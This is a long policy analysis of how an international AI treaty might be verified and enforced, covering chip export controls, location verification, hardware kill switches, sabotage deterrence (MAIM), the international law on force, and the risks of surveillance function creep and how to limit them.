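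At Bridgetown, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a foreign company's models in an emergency, and that the right to use it should be a condition of buying them. This kind of control involves no inspection, and a small state could write it into a contract today. It would stop a model the country had bought, but not an attack from a model running somewhere else.

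At the summit, Guterres called for a common framework that includes independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. Xinhua reports that he wants states to develop it within a year. The summit's formal request, as allAfrica quotes him, was only that they "begin discussions". The next day he asked the Security Council for common methods to "evaluate and verify risks", in the words of Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Verifying risks means testing what a model can do, which a company could allow in its own office. Guterres hasn't said who would have the power to verify compliance by checking whether a government has kept its word. His term ends in December, so his successor will have to pursue the idea.

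*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), issued in September by the leaders of 20 countries and published on the Finnish president's website, is the most explicit about verification. The leaders ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI reaches certain abilities. Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa are among the signatories. Most of the signatories have few of the sites that inspectors would visit, so inspection would place little burden on them.

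### Would a crisis bring consent?

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing are too great to ignore. Some researchers apply similar reasoning to an AI pause. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind argues that it is too early to pause. Patel introduces the discussion with the words "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." Erdil and his opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo, agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty will be necessary.

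Past disasters give this view only partial support.

| Crisis | What governments did next | Time taken | New inspections? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Moscow-Washington hotline, then the partial test ban | 8 to 10 months | No |
| Chernobyl nuclear accident, 1986 | Conventions on early warning and assistance | 5 months | No |
| Discovery of Iraq's programme, 1991 | Additional Protocol | 6 years | Yes, in states that accept it |
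| Anthrax letters in the United States, 2001 | Talks on biological inspections collapsed | None | No |
| Sarin attack in Syria, 2013 | Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention | Under 2 months | Yes, under threat of force |
| COVID-19, from 2020 | WHO Pandemic Agreement | 5 years | No |

These six cases aren't a representative sample, but in them governments moved fastest when they agreed only to warn or talk to one another. They accepted new inspections slowly or, in Syria's case, under threat. The anthrax letters are the clearest evidence that a frightening attack doesn't always make states more willing to accept inspection. The letters killed five people, yet within weeks the United States was trying to end the negotiations on inspection. After COVID-19 killed millions, states adopted an agreement that expressly denies the World Health Organization any authority to dictate national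 policy.

States have also accepted inspection without a disaster first. The Soviet Union agreed to the INF inspections after a change in leadership, when Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to cut military spending and reduce tension. Attention to AI is already growing. At the UN General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about it, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The hacking incidents of 2026 were small crises that led to small commitments. They helped to prompt the September call, whose signatories mention AI systems breaking into real networks.

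The response to a crisis depends partly on its cause. An accident during a giant training run would strengthen the case for inspecting data centres, whereas an attack by one person with an open-weight model would not, and might lead frightened governments to monitor content instead. Governments would also choose from the tools that were ready, which is a reason to test monitoring equipment before it is needed. If they took as long to respond as they did after Iraq, algorithmic progress at the rate described earlier would by then have cut the computing needed for the same dangerous model by a factor of about 500.

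## What can be done about a state that refuses?

A treaty binds only the governments that accept it. If most countries agreed to cap AI training, one might still refuse to join, and another might join and then build a secret data centre. The others could withhold benefits from either state, stop it from buying chips, interfere with the chips it has or attack its data centre. Each step would intrude further on its sovereignty than the one before.

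| Measure | Effect on the refusing state | Position in law | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld benefits | No share in the members' AI or markets | Lawful unless a trade agreement promises access | Little effect on a state with its own AI |
| Sanctions | Less trade, finance and travel | Usually lawful | Other countries may keep trading |
| Denial of chips | No new AI chips from abroad | Usually lawful | Smuggling and home production |
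| Location checks | The supplier learns roughly where chips are | Lawful if the buyer agreed | A smuggler can take the chips offline |
| Remote disabling | The chips stop working | Disputed without consent | Buyers avoid such chips |
| Sabotage | Delay | Usually unlawful | Backups and retaliation |
| Force | Destruction of the site | Unlawful, with two exceptions | War |

### Withheld benefits and sanctions

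Under the MIRI draft, members could get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly every other state with these benefits.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the 2025 book on superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has harsher terms. Members could not sell outsiders any computer chip made with 28-nanometre or more advanced technology unless the treaty's agency authorised the sale. Cars, phones and medical equipment contain such chips, so a government that objected only to the AI rules could see much of its industry run short of parts.

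A state that wanted to leave the treaty would also have to give twelve months' notice, then surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. This clause would prevent a state from doing what North Korea did in 2003, when it announced its withdrawal from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and kept its reactor and its plutonium. But some governments might not join a treaty that made them give up their data centres if they left.

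A state may generally stop trading with another unless it has promised otherwise. In 1986 the International Court of Justice declined to treat an American trade embargo on Nicaragua as unlawful intervention. China and many developing countries still object to sanctions that the UN Security Council hasn't approved.

Sanctions have a mixed record against weapons programmes. The UN Security Council first imposed them on North Korea after its nuclear test in 2006, and the country has since carried out five more. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in return for relief from most sanctions, but that was nine years after the Council first imposed them. An AI training run takes only months, so sanctions would have to work mainly as a threat.

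### Denying chips

AI chips are a more precise target because so few companies can make them. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Haydn Belfield, who describes these controls as "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime".

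American policy has changed repeatedly since then. The government withdrew the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a wider set of export limits, before it took full effect. Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) reported that the Senate voted in October 2025 to make chipmakers serve American customers first. Congress left that measure out of the final law.

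Washington still lets Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China case by case, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The Washington Examiner cites a January 2026 Reuters report that Beijing had let three of its largest technology companies buy H200s while also promoting Chinese chips.

Congress may soon fix some of this policy in law. On 8 December 2026, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, describe three sets of measures:

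- Congress would gain power over exports of advanced chips. According to Chris McGuire, a former White House official, the bill would ban sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. The Commerce Department would also have to require licences for remote access to AI chips.
- Businesses would have to track their chips to combat smuggling.
- The MATCH Act would press allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. McGuire said that lawmakers had softened it but that it would still stop exports of several critical tools.

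The House had not yet voted on the text. Its prospects looked good because the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee supported the chip measures (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*) and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Beijing had denounced the measures in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

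Enforcement is the harder part, because the controls give officials no way to track a chip after its sale, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out. The office responsible has so few resources that stopping smugglers has proved almost impossible, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that smuggled chips may provide up to 30% of China's computing for inference and up to 40% for training. If the 40% figure were right, smuggling would have raised China's training capacity by two-thirds. Both figures are upper limits, and GeoComply has a commercial interest in the issue because it sells location checks.

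Court cases give a firmer but much smaller number. In August 2025, American prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals with conspiring to export chips worth tens of millions of dollars. At $30,000 each, $50 million would buy about 1,700 H100s. That is very little for a country of China's size, but a hundred times the number at which the MIRI draft would require registration.

### Finding a chip by timing its replies

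The location checks described earlier time a chip's signed reply to a computer in a known place, called a landmark. If t is the time between question and answer, and c is the speed of light, the greatest possible distance between the chip and the landmark is:

distance = c × t / 2

A cheat can make a chip look further from the landmark by delaying its reply, but can't make it look nearer. Only the chip holds its secret key, so a relay beside the landmark would have to forward the message to the real chip and wait for the signature. The method fails if somebody extracts the key, because any computer near the landmark could then pose as the chip.

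The distances in the table are upper limits. The last column is lower because light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre, and real cables rarely run straight.

| Time to reply | Furthest possible distance | Furthest distance through straight fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 150 km | 100 km |
| 5 milliseconds | 750 km | 500 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km | 1,000 km |
| 20 milliseconds | 3,000 km | 2,000 km |

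Suppose a company in Singapore buys a chip, and a landmark server in the city gets a reply from it in 5 milliseconds. The chip can't be in China, because if smugglers had moved it to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, the reply would take at least 17 milliseconds. A chip in Hanoi would be harder to place. The Chinese border is less than 150 kilometres away, so even a one-millisecond reply could come from either country. Timing can therefore often identify the region, and sometimes the country, but not the building.

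Engineers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia H100s (Dorsey, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, 2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules in the proposed Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, recalled that Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that Nvidia had also announced in December 2025 that it had developed technology that could meet some of the requirements.

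The bill became less strict as it moved through Congress. An August 2025 version (House Rules Committee, 2025) would have required every covered chip to permit location checks before export. A March 2026 version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including periodic audits at the customer's site. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, sensibly objects that an owner who knows when auditors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand.

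A smuggler can also disconnect a chip from outside networks, since training a model doesn't require the internet. The supplier would then know that the chip had stopped responding, but not where it was. The supplier could still refuse to sell more chips to a customer whose previous purchases had stopped responding. To stop the missing chips from working, the supplier would need some control over the hardware.

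### A switch in another country's data centre

The simplest control is a command that shuts a chip down, but a chip that is offline won't receive it. A licence that expires would avoid this problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design with 10,000 small security blocks on each chip. Each block would hold an allowance of computing that runs down as the chip works. When the allowance ran out, the block would cut off essential circuits unless the chip had received a newly signed licence. The blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100's transistors. As of April 2026, such chips still needed research and development.

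Expiring licences would also give the supplier much more power over honest customers. If a war, a software fault or a political dispute stopped renewals, every hospital and bank that used the chips would be unable to use them within weeks. A thief who stole the signing key could issue licences to smugglers.

If a customer agrees to such a switch in a contract, the supplier could use it over an unpaid bill without raising a question of sovereignty. The question does arise if the supplier's government can order the supplier to use it. When the United States cut off two Anthropic models in June 2026, it stopped a service that ran on an American company's machines. A switch in the chips would let it disable machines that foreigners owned, in their own country. That would be much like seizing the computers, a power that Huber's definition of sovereignty reserves to the local government.

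Governments disagree about whether international law forbids this. France holds that a cyber operation that causes effects on its territory can violate its sovereignty. Britain doesn't recognise a separate sovereignty rule for cyber operations and asks instead whether they amount to unlawful intervention. The target state's consent would resolve the legal question in most cases, but a state that had refused a treaty would be unlikely to agree to a switch for enforcing it.

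China objected before any law required such controls. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for location tracking and to claims that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors.

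Nvidia later summarised its policy as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes this and replies that the bill's supporters agree. It says that nothing in the bill may be read as requiring a kill switch or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.

The exclusion answers part of China's objection, because a location check reveals where a chip is but can't turn it off. However, a Chinese official has no easy way to confirm that an American chip contains only the location check, and a later Congress could require an off switch. One remedy would be a licence that both governments had to sign, which the buyer's government could refuse to sign but could not force the supplier to renew, so the buyer would still depend on the supplier. If either signature were enough, the buyer would be safe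 from a shutdown, but the supplier could no longer use the switch against it.

### Threatening to sabotage a dangerous project

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence that doesn't require the target's consent. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into an advantage nobody could overcome. It would threaten to sabotage the rival's project before that happened, and if each side expected this, neither would start such a project.

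The name MAIM alludes to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. Wildeford develops the comparison in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Under MAIM, a state would begin with covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run. It could then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. To make this less dangerous, rivals would tell each other in advance what would trigger each step, build data centres far from cities and allow some inspection.

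Hendrycks's example of a trigger is a project in which thousands of AIs do AI research without people. He expects such a project to take months to produce a superintelligence, which would give a rival enough time to notice and disrupt it.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) doubts that a rival would have that much time, or could recognise when to attack. Laboratories automate research gradually, so there would be no single point at which an attack was clearly justified. A model built to write software may also turn out to be good at AI research. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* likewise argues that observing a rival's progress is harder than the MAIM proposal assumes.

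Using the threat of sabotage to persuade a rival to accept inspection is also circular, because without inspection a government may not know when to carry out the threat. It could threaten targets it can see, such as power stations, but MIRI points out that this would be a much more dangerous kind of coercion.

Another objection to sabotage is that it mostly causes delay. Developers save copies of a model during training and can return to the last good one. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. If an attack disabled 11% of a data centre's chips and the rest kept working, a 90-day training run would take about 11 days longer. MIRI reports that in war games, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the projects but didn't stop them.

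Delay alone may not deter a government that expects to dominate the world if it succeeds. Under the earlier condition for cheating, if the prize is 100 times as large as the loss from a failed attempt, the chance of failure has to exceed 99% to deter it. Leaders may be more cautious than this calculation suggests, because many would not risk a vast investment or a war even for a very large prize.

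Better security could make mutual deterrence less stable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, states could threaten them only with missiles. The paper also says that deterrence has an advantage over an arms race because it slows both sides.

MIRI would prefer to draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Rivals can observe those activities more easily, and stopping them would leave more time to react. But a government would then be threatening to attack a data centre before anyone had built a dangerous model there.

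### What the MIRI draft would allow

The MIRI draft puts similar threats into a treaty. If a member broke the rules, the treaty's Executive Council could require closer monitoring, order the member to surrender hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. Members would begin with export controls against states outside the treaty. If these failed, members would normally try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council before doing anything more drastic.

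Protective Actions include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A single member could take them without the Council's prior approval if it had credible evidence that somebody was developing superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or was about to. The action would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the member would have to publish the action's purpose and the conditions under which it would end. The member could not use the threat as a pretext to change a government or take territory.

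The Council would review each action afterwards, but the United States and China could each block its decisions, so it would be unlikely to rule against either. The companion draft's council of 15 decides by majority vote, which would make the review more independent.

Under the companion draft, any unauthorised AI development above its limits also "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A country that used more than 10²⁴ operations to train a model for its own languages could then become a lawful target in the members' eyes, even if it had no interest in superintelligence. Scher and colleagues argue that explicit threats make a state less likely to miscalculate, because it knows what will happen. This is a fair point, but the threat seems out of proportion to a training limit set below the level of leading models in 2025.

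### What the law allows

The UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. One exception is self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", under Article 51. The other is action the Security Council authorises under Chapter VII, which deals with threats to peace.

Scher and colleagues rely on Article 51 and argue that the speed and scale of the danger may require acting first. Many lawyers accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, but only in narrow circumstances. The usual test comes from a dispute over the American steamer *Caroline*, which British forces destroyed in 1837. The US secretary of state wrote afterwards that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A training run that might produce a dangerous model in several months is not an armed attack and would almost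 certainly fail that test.

Israel made a similar argument after it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and the Security Council condemned the raid unanimously. The raid also failed to end the ambitions of Iraq, which went on to build the secret enrichment programme that inspectors discovered only in 1991. Scher and colleagues cite later cases, including Stuxnet and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. These cases show that states sometimes use sabotage and force to stop weapons programmes, but not that the law permits it.

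A treaty among other countries can't remove an outsider's legal protection from attack. Under the MIRI draft, members would agree not to treat one another's strikes as aggression, but that agreement wouldn't bind a state that never signed. The UN Charter also prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it.

The Security Council could make action against such a state lawful by ordering every country to impose sanctions or by authorising force. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. The Council could therefore act against a small state that none of those five would protect, but not against the United States or China, which train most of the largest models. Force against a nuclear-armed state would be extremely dangerous even if it were lawful.

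The law is slightly more permissive after an attack. Suppose the person in the flat caused mass deaths abroad and the local government still refused to act. The United States and several other countries claim a right to use force in self-defence where the host state is "unwilling or unable" to stop such an attacker. Many governments reject that doctrine. A strike could prevent a second attack from the same machines, but it would not remove copies of the model elsewhere.

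### How long chip denial can work

Denying a state chips is the strongest measure on the list short of attacking property, but it weakens with time. Scher and colleagues observe that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the world's supply. A country can fall far behind the leaders and still have enough chips for a forbidden training run.

Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ operations to train today, or about 79,000 chip-years at the realistic H100 speed used earlier. If better algorithms keep halving that number every eight months, a state with a fixed stock of chips can simply wait until the run would take a year:

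wait in months = 8 × log₂(79,000 / number of chips)

| H100s the state already has | Wait before it can train the model in a year |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | None |
| 10,000 | 2 years |
| 1,000 | 4.2 years |
| 100 | 6.4 years |

Each tenfold cut in the number of chips adds about 27 months of delay. Two or four years might be enough to prepare defences or negotiate, so denial has some value even if it eventually fails. The calculation assumes that the state gets no new chips and can use other countries' research. A ban on publishing better methods, as in the MIRI draft, would lengthen the delay.

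China can add to its stock of chips by making its own. In June 2025, an American official told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. If each were half as fast as an H100, they could together complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month. Most other countries have no comparable industry, so denying them chips could work for much longer, but only if China joined in, since it could otherwise become their supplier.

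Chipmaking tools are the part of the supply a rival would find hardest to replace, which is why the MATCH Act concentrates on them. Under the companion draft, even transfers of these tools between members would need approval from the treaty's agency, which would first judge whether the buyer might divert them or leave the treaty. That would prolong the suppliers' control, but it would also keep members dependent on the suppliers.

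The chip features that would make denial more reliable may arrive late. If Western control over chip supplies halved every five to ten years from April 2026, and on-chip meters became common between late 2031 and 2034, between a third and two-thirds of that control would remain when the meters became common. Buyers who feared a hidden switch would have another reason to choose Chinese chips, which would lack American location checks.

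The United States currently uses its control of chips against China, whereas under the MIRI draft the two countries would use it together against everyone else. The current policy may keep China behind for some years, but it also gives China a strong reason to build its own chip supply. Once it had one, denying chips to other countries would be impossible without China's help.

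## Would the monitoring stay within its limits?

If inspectors keep a register of AI chips for a treaty, it could also help a government find a newspaper's computers. A licence that stops a forbidden training run could also stop other work on the same chip. Many critics of narrow monitoring therefore worry more about what a later government could do with the equipment than about the first rules. Researchers call the extension of a law or technology beyond its original purpose *function creep*.

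### Monitoring systems that grew

| System | Original purpose | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Section 215, an American law of 2001 | Giving the FBI business records relevant to an investigation | From 2006, a court let another agency use it to collect phone records in bulk |
| Section 702, an American law of 2008 | Collecting the messages of foreigners abroad | The FBI searched the results for Americans; in 2024 Congress added drug trafficking to its purposes and made more kinds of company cooperate |
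| Eurodac, an EU fingerprint database opened in 2003 | Deciding which country handles an asylum claim | Police gained access in 2015; a 2024 law added facial images and lowered the minimum age from 14 to 6 |
| UN weapons inspections in Iraq from 1991 | Finding banned weapons | American intelligence used the inspectors' equipment to eavesdrop on Iraq's military, as newspapers revealed in 1999 |

The phone records show how this can happen without anyone planning it. Medine (2014), then chairman of the US government's privacy watchdog, gives the history in *Statement of David Medine*. In late 2001, after the September 11 attacks, the National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting records of who had phoned whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The programme first relied on presidential orders lasting 30 to 45 days each. In May 2006 a secret intelligence court approved it under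 Section 215, then renewed the approval about every 90 days. At that rate, the court would have renewed it about 28 times before Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the programme in June 2013.

The court had accepted that nearly all the call records of certain phone companies were "relevant" to terrorism investigations. Medine's board concluded that the law did not support this, though two of its five members disagreed. The search rules also reached further than they seemed to. Analysts could start only from a number that an official reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism, but they could follow its contacts for three steps. If everyone had 75 contacts and none overlapped, one suspect's number would lead to about 428,000 others (75 + 75² + 75³).

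The board found no bad faith and blamed breaches of the rules on the programme's size and technical complexity, which an AI monitoring network might share. A year after the report, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, noted that the government still had not followed the board's advice to end the programme. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

Eurodac grew differently, because elected politicians widened it in public through ordinary legislation. Greater openness would not have stopped them, nor would it stop members of an AI treaty from openly voting for broader monitoring.

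The Iraqi case is the closest precedent for AI inspectors. The eavesdropping exploited access that Iraq had granted for another purpose, and it confirmed the fear of spying that makes governments refuse inspection. The UN then set up a new inspectorate with its own employees instead of staff on loan from governments.

### A system that mostly kept to its purpose

The US Treasury's Terrorist Finance Tracking Program became narrower over time. Soon after September 2001, the Treasury began ordering SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, to hand over records stored in the United States. Ballard reports in *US authorities had free rein over world's bank data* that this went on without oversight for up to five years while SWIFT negotiated limits.

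The European Union gained leverage in January 2010, when SWIFT changed its network and stopped keeping copies of all European messages on American servers. The US Treasury then needed European consent. The European Parliament rejected the first agreement but that summer accepted a revised one, which allows searches only for terrorism and its financing.

The European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022) describes the controls. Europol, the EU's police agency, checks each American request for data. Analysts must enter a search's link to terrorism before they can run it. Independent overseers, one of whom the Commission appoints, can block a search as it happens. Between December 2018 and November 2021, they checked all 29,807 searches, questioned 697 and blocked 114 for being too broad. The database isn't connected to any other, and auditors monitor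 the deletion of old records.

The programme has weak points too. The volume of data remains secret. The programme's purpose has not expanded, but European requests for searches rose from 15 in the first six months to 508 in the latest three years, or from 2.5 a month to 14. The European Commission's *On the joint review of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022) expresses overall satisfaction but asks the Treasury for written procedures on how long it keeps the data that analysts extract.

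Good controls on one agency also don't restrain other agencies. In October 2013, after press reports that the NSA was tapping SWIFT's data directly, the European Parliament voted 280 to 254 to ask for the agreement's suspension (European Parliament's *Resolution on the suspension of the TFTP agreement* (2013)). The vote wasn't binding, and the Commission kept the agreement in force.

The main difference from the phone programme is that an outsider controlled something the American government needed. Europe could withhold the data and had its own overseer on site. The intelligence court approved the phone programme in secret after hearing only the government's side. One success can't prove this arrangement always works. Nobody knows what share of monitoring systems grow beyond their limits, because scandals attract more attention than systems that keep to their rules.

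### The same fear about AI chips

In *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, Vipra warns of function creep in chips that a third party can monitor or switch off. Vipra expects governments to use such controls against any computing they consider inconvenient, including ordinary business by companies out of favour. As a precedent, Vipra cites police forces that introduced facial recognition to find missing children and ended up using it for mass surveillance.

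Vipra makes three further points about relations between states:

- If the United States required controls on exported chips, no other country could verify that it wasn't making uncontrolled chips for itself or hiding a back door in the exported ones.
- Countries that feared the controls would build their own chips, so the controls would fail at their original purpose. The power to watch people and companies would remain.
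- Trust has to come before an agreement, so technology that lets rivals check each other can't replace it.

The second point is the most worrying, because it means a useless system could still be dangerous. The third goes too far, since the United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other deeply when they began inspecting each other's missile factories. Vipra also treats all hardware controls alike, but a timed location check gives a government much less power than an off switch.

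That distinction holds only if nobody can change what the chip does later. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) suggested that officials could change export rules on chips through a software update. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) also proposes adaptable controls, as a basis for international governance. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the proposed design would add a processor to watch every instruction and all data entering or leaving the AI chip. Adaptable rules are useful when AI changes quickly, but they also let a government widen the monitoring without replacing any hardware.

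The monitoring already has other proposed uses. Gomes suggests chip-level tools for five threats, including sanctions evasion and the copying of companies' models. Vipra predicted that hardware controls might end up mainly protecting intellectual property.

Supporters of such controls reply that the alternatives could be worse. In December 2024, CNAS argued that without export controls, preventing malicious use "could require an intrusive surveillance regime". If so, monitoring chips might make it unnecessary for governments to monitor people.

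Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) favour using computing power to govern AI, but warn in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that intrusive measures could infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian governments. They write that "some things are better ungoverned". They think controls before any harm occurs make sense only where the harm would be too great for anyone to compensate, as in a catastrophe. For most misuse of AI, they prefer penalties afterwards.

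### Governments that already censor

A global limit on AI use would probably rely on national authorities, some of which already suppress dissent. *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty* is a Just Security article by people who co-wrote the *Freedom on the Net* report for Freedom House, an American group that rates political freedom. It says that government investment in AI may enable censorship and surveillance, especially in authoritarian states.

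China and Vietnam require chatbots to follow the Communist Party's line on sensitive subjects. In a November 2025 experiment by the research lab Gazzetta, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek had more information about labour organising in China than ChatGPT or Gemini but suppressed more of it. Chinese police have used facial recognition to track protests. Thailand and Vietnam have also invested in national AI while restricting criticism of the authorities, and the report predicts that Thai models will inherit those restrictions.

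These governments began censoring without a treaty, but a treaty could still give them better classifiers, which they could redirect from pathogens to labour disputes. It could also give them an excuse to describe political filters as part of their international obligations. A power meter on a data centre would be much less useful for censorship.

### What human-rights law would allow

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy. More than 170 states have joined it, including the United States. China has signed it but not ratified it. Courts and UN bodies commonly apply three tests to surveillance:

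- *Legality*: a clear, public law must authorise the monitoring and limit officials' discretion.
- *Necessity*: the monitoring must serve a legitimate aim that a less intrusive measure could not achieve.
- *Proportionality*: the benefit must justify the harm to people's rights.

The leading European judgment on bulk interception is *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in May 2021. It concerned programmes, revealed by Snowden, in which British intelligence collected huge amounts of internet traffic and searched it automatically. The court held that states may intercept communications in bulk if they have safeguards at every stage, including independent approval at the start and independent review afterwards. It reasoned that the intrusion begins when the state collects the messages and grows as software searches them, analysts read them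 and officials keep or share the results.

Britain's system failed for three reasons. A minister, not an independent body, approved the warrants. Warrant applications did not state the categories of search terms. Analysts could use terms linked to a particular person, such as an email address, without prior internal approval.

The judgment binds neither the United States nor China, but European law can influence them through trade. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States because of American surveillance. The United States responded with an executive order that added requirements of necessity and proportionality to its rules for intercepting communications, according to the EU's data-protection board (EDPB, 2024). A later president could revoke that order.

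Facility monitoring could pass the three tests fairly easily. A power meter on a site with 10,000 AI chips records a company's electricity use, not anybody's conversations. A published law would have to say which sites would be monitored and what inspectors could do with the readings. If the meter couldn't detect violations of a very low training cap, the government would struggle to show that it was necessary. Interviews with researchers and checks on their job changes, as in the MIRI draft, would need much stronger justification because they intrude on individuals.

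Content monitoring by a provider might also pass if it were narrow enough. The arrangement outlined earlier, which has a short list of forbidden uses and requires a court order to open a conversation, would meet many of the European court's requirements if an independent body approved the classifiers. Automated scanning would still count as an interference, even if no person saw most of the messages.

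A global surveillance system would be much harder to justify as proportionate. In the earlier example, only one flag in 100,000 was correct. The monitor would also need access to private computers. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the same European court ruled that requiring the messaging service Telegram to help the authorities decrypt messages was disproportionate, because compliance would have weakened security for every user. A law that put monitoring software on every home computer would be open to the same objection.

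### Which safeguards are more than promises

Some safeguards depend on officials keeping their word, and others physically prevent officials from breaking it. Most proposed safeguards can take either form.

| Safeguard | As a promise | As a technical barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum scale | The treaty exempts small users | Small sites and consumer chips contain no monitoring equipment |
| Open designs | The supplier publishes its plans | Rivals open random chips and compare them with the plans |
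| Several approvals | Governments agree to consult one another | The hardware acts only on several parties' signatures |
| Deletion | Officials agree to erase old records | The equipment never records the sensitive data |
| Expiry | The legal power lapses unless lawmakers renew it | The monitor stops unless several parties sign a renewal |

Heim and colleagues would exempt small-scale computing and require identity checks only for direct buyers of large amounts of cloud computing. Muffett, in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, expects laws limiting how much computing power people may have at home. Heim and colleagues don't propose such limits, but better algorithms will create pressure for them. If governments halved the MIRI draft's registration threshold of 16 H100s every eight months to keep pace with those algorithms, it would reach a single H100 in 32 months. A treaty exemption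 for small-scale computing is therefore a weak promise, because the reason for narrowing it will keep getting stronger. Leaving monitoring equipment out of small machines is a better safeguard, since a government that changed its mind would have to wait for people to replace their computers.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that Petrie and colleagues recommend open-source security designs, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, for the extra processor. A rival could then check the design for a hidden off switch, but it would also need to know that the factory had followed the design. If 1% of the chips in a large shipment had been altered, opening 300 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. At $30,000 per chip, that would cost $9 million. The calculation assumes that a laboratory can recognise every alteration, which is hard on a chip with 80 billion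 transistors. Even if every chip matched the published design, somebody could later abuse a power that the design openly includes.

Heim and colleagues describe a "start switch" that several parties would control together through cryptography, much as some nuclear weapons need codes from more than one person. The same method could protect an off switch or the key to stored conversations. Suppose five key-holders decide independently, each with a 30% chance of approving an abusive request and a 90% chance of approving a proper one.

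| Signatures required | Abusive requests that succeed | Proper requests that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 16% | 99% |
| 4 of 5 | 3% | 92% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.2% | 59% |

These numbers are invented, and real key-holders might all yield to the same pressure. Even rival governments may all want to watch their own citizens, so at least one key should belong to a body that no government controls, such as an independent court.

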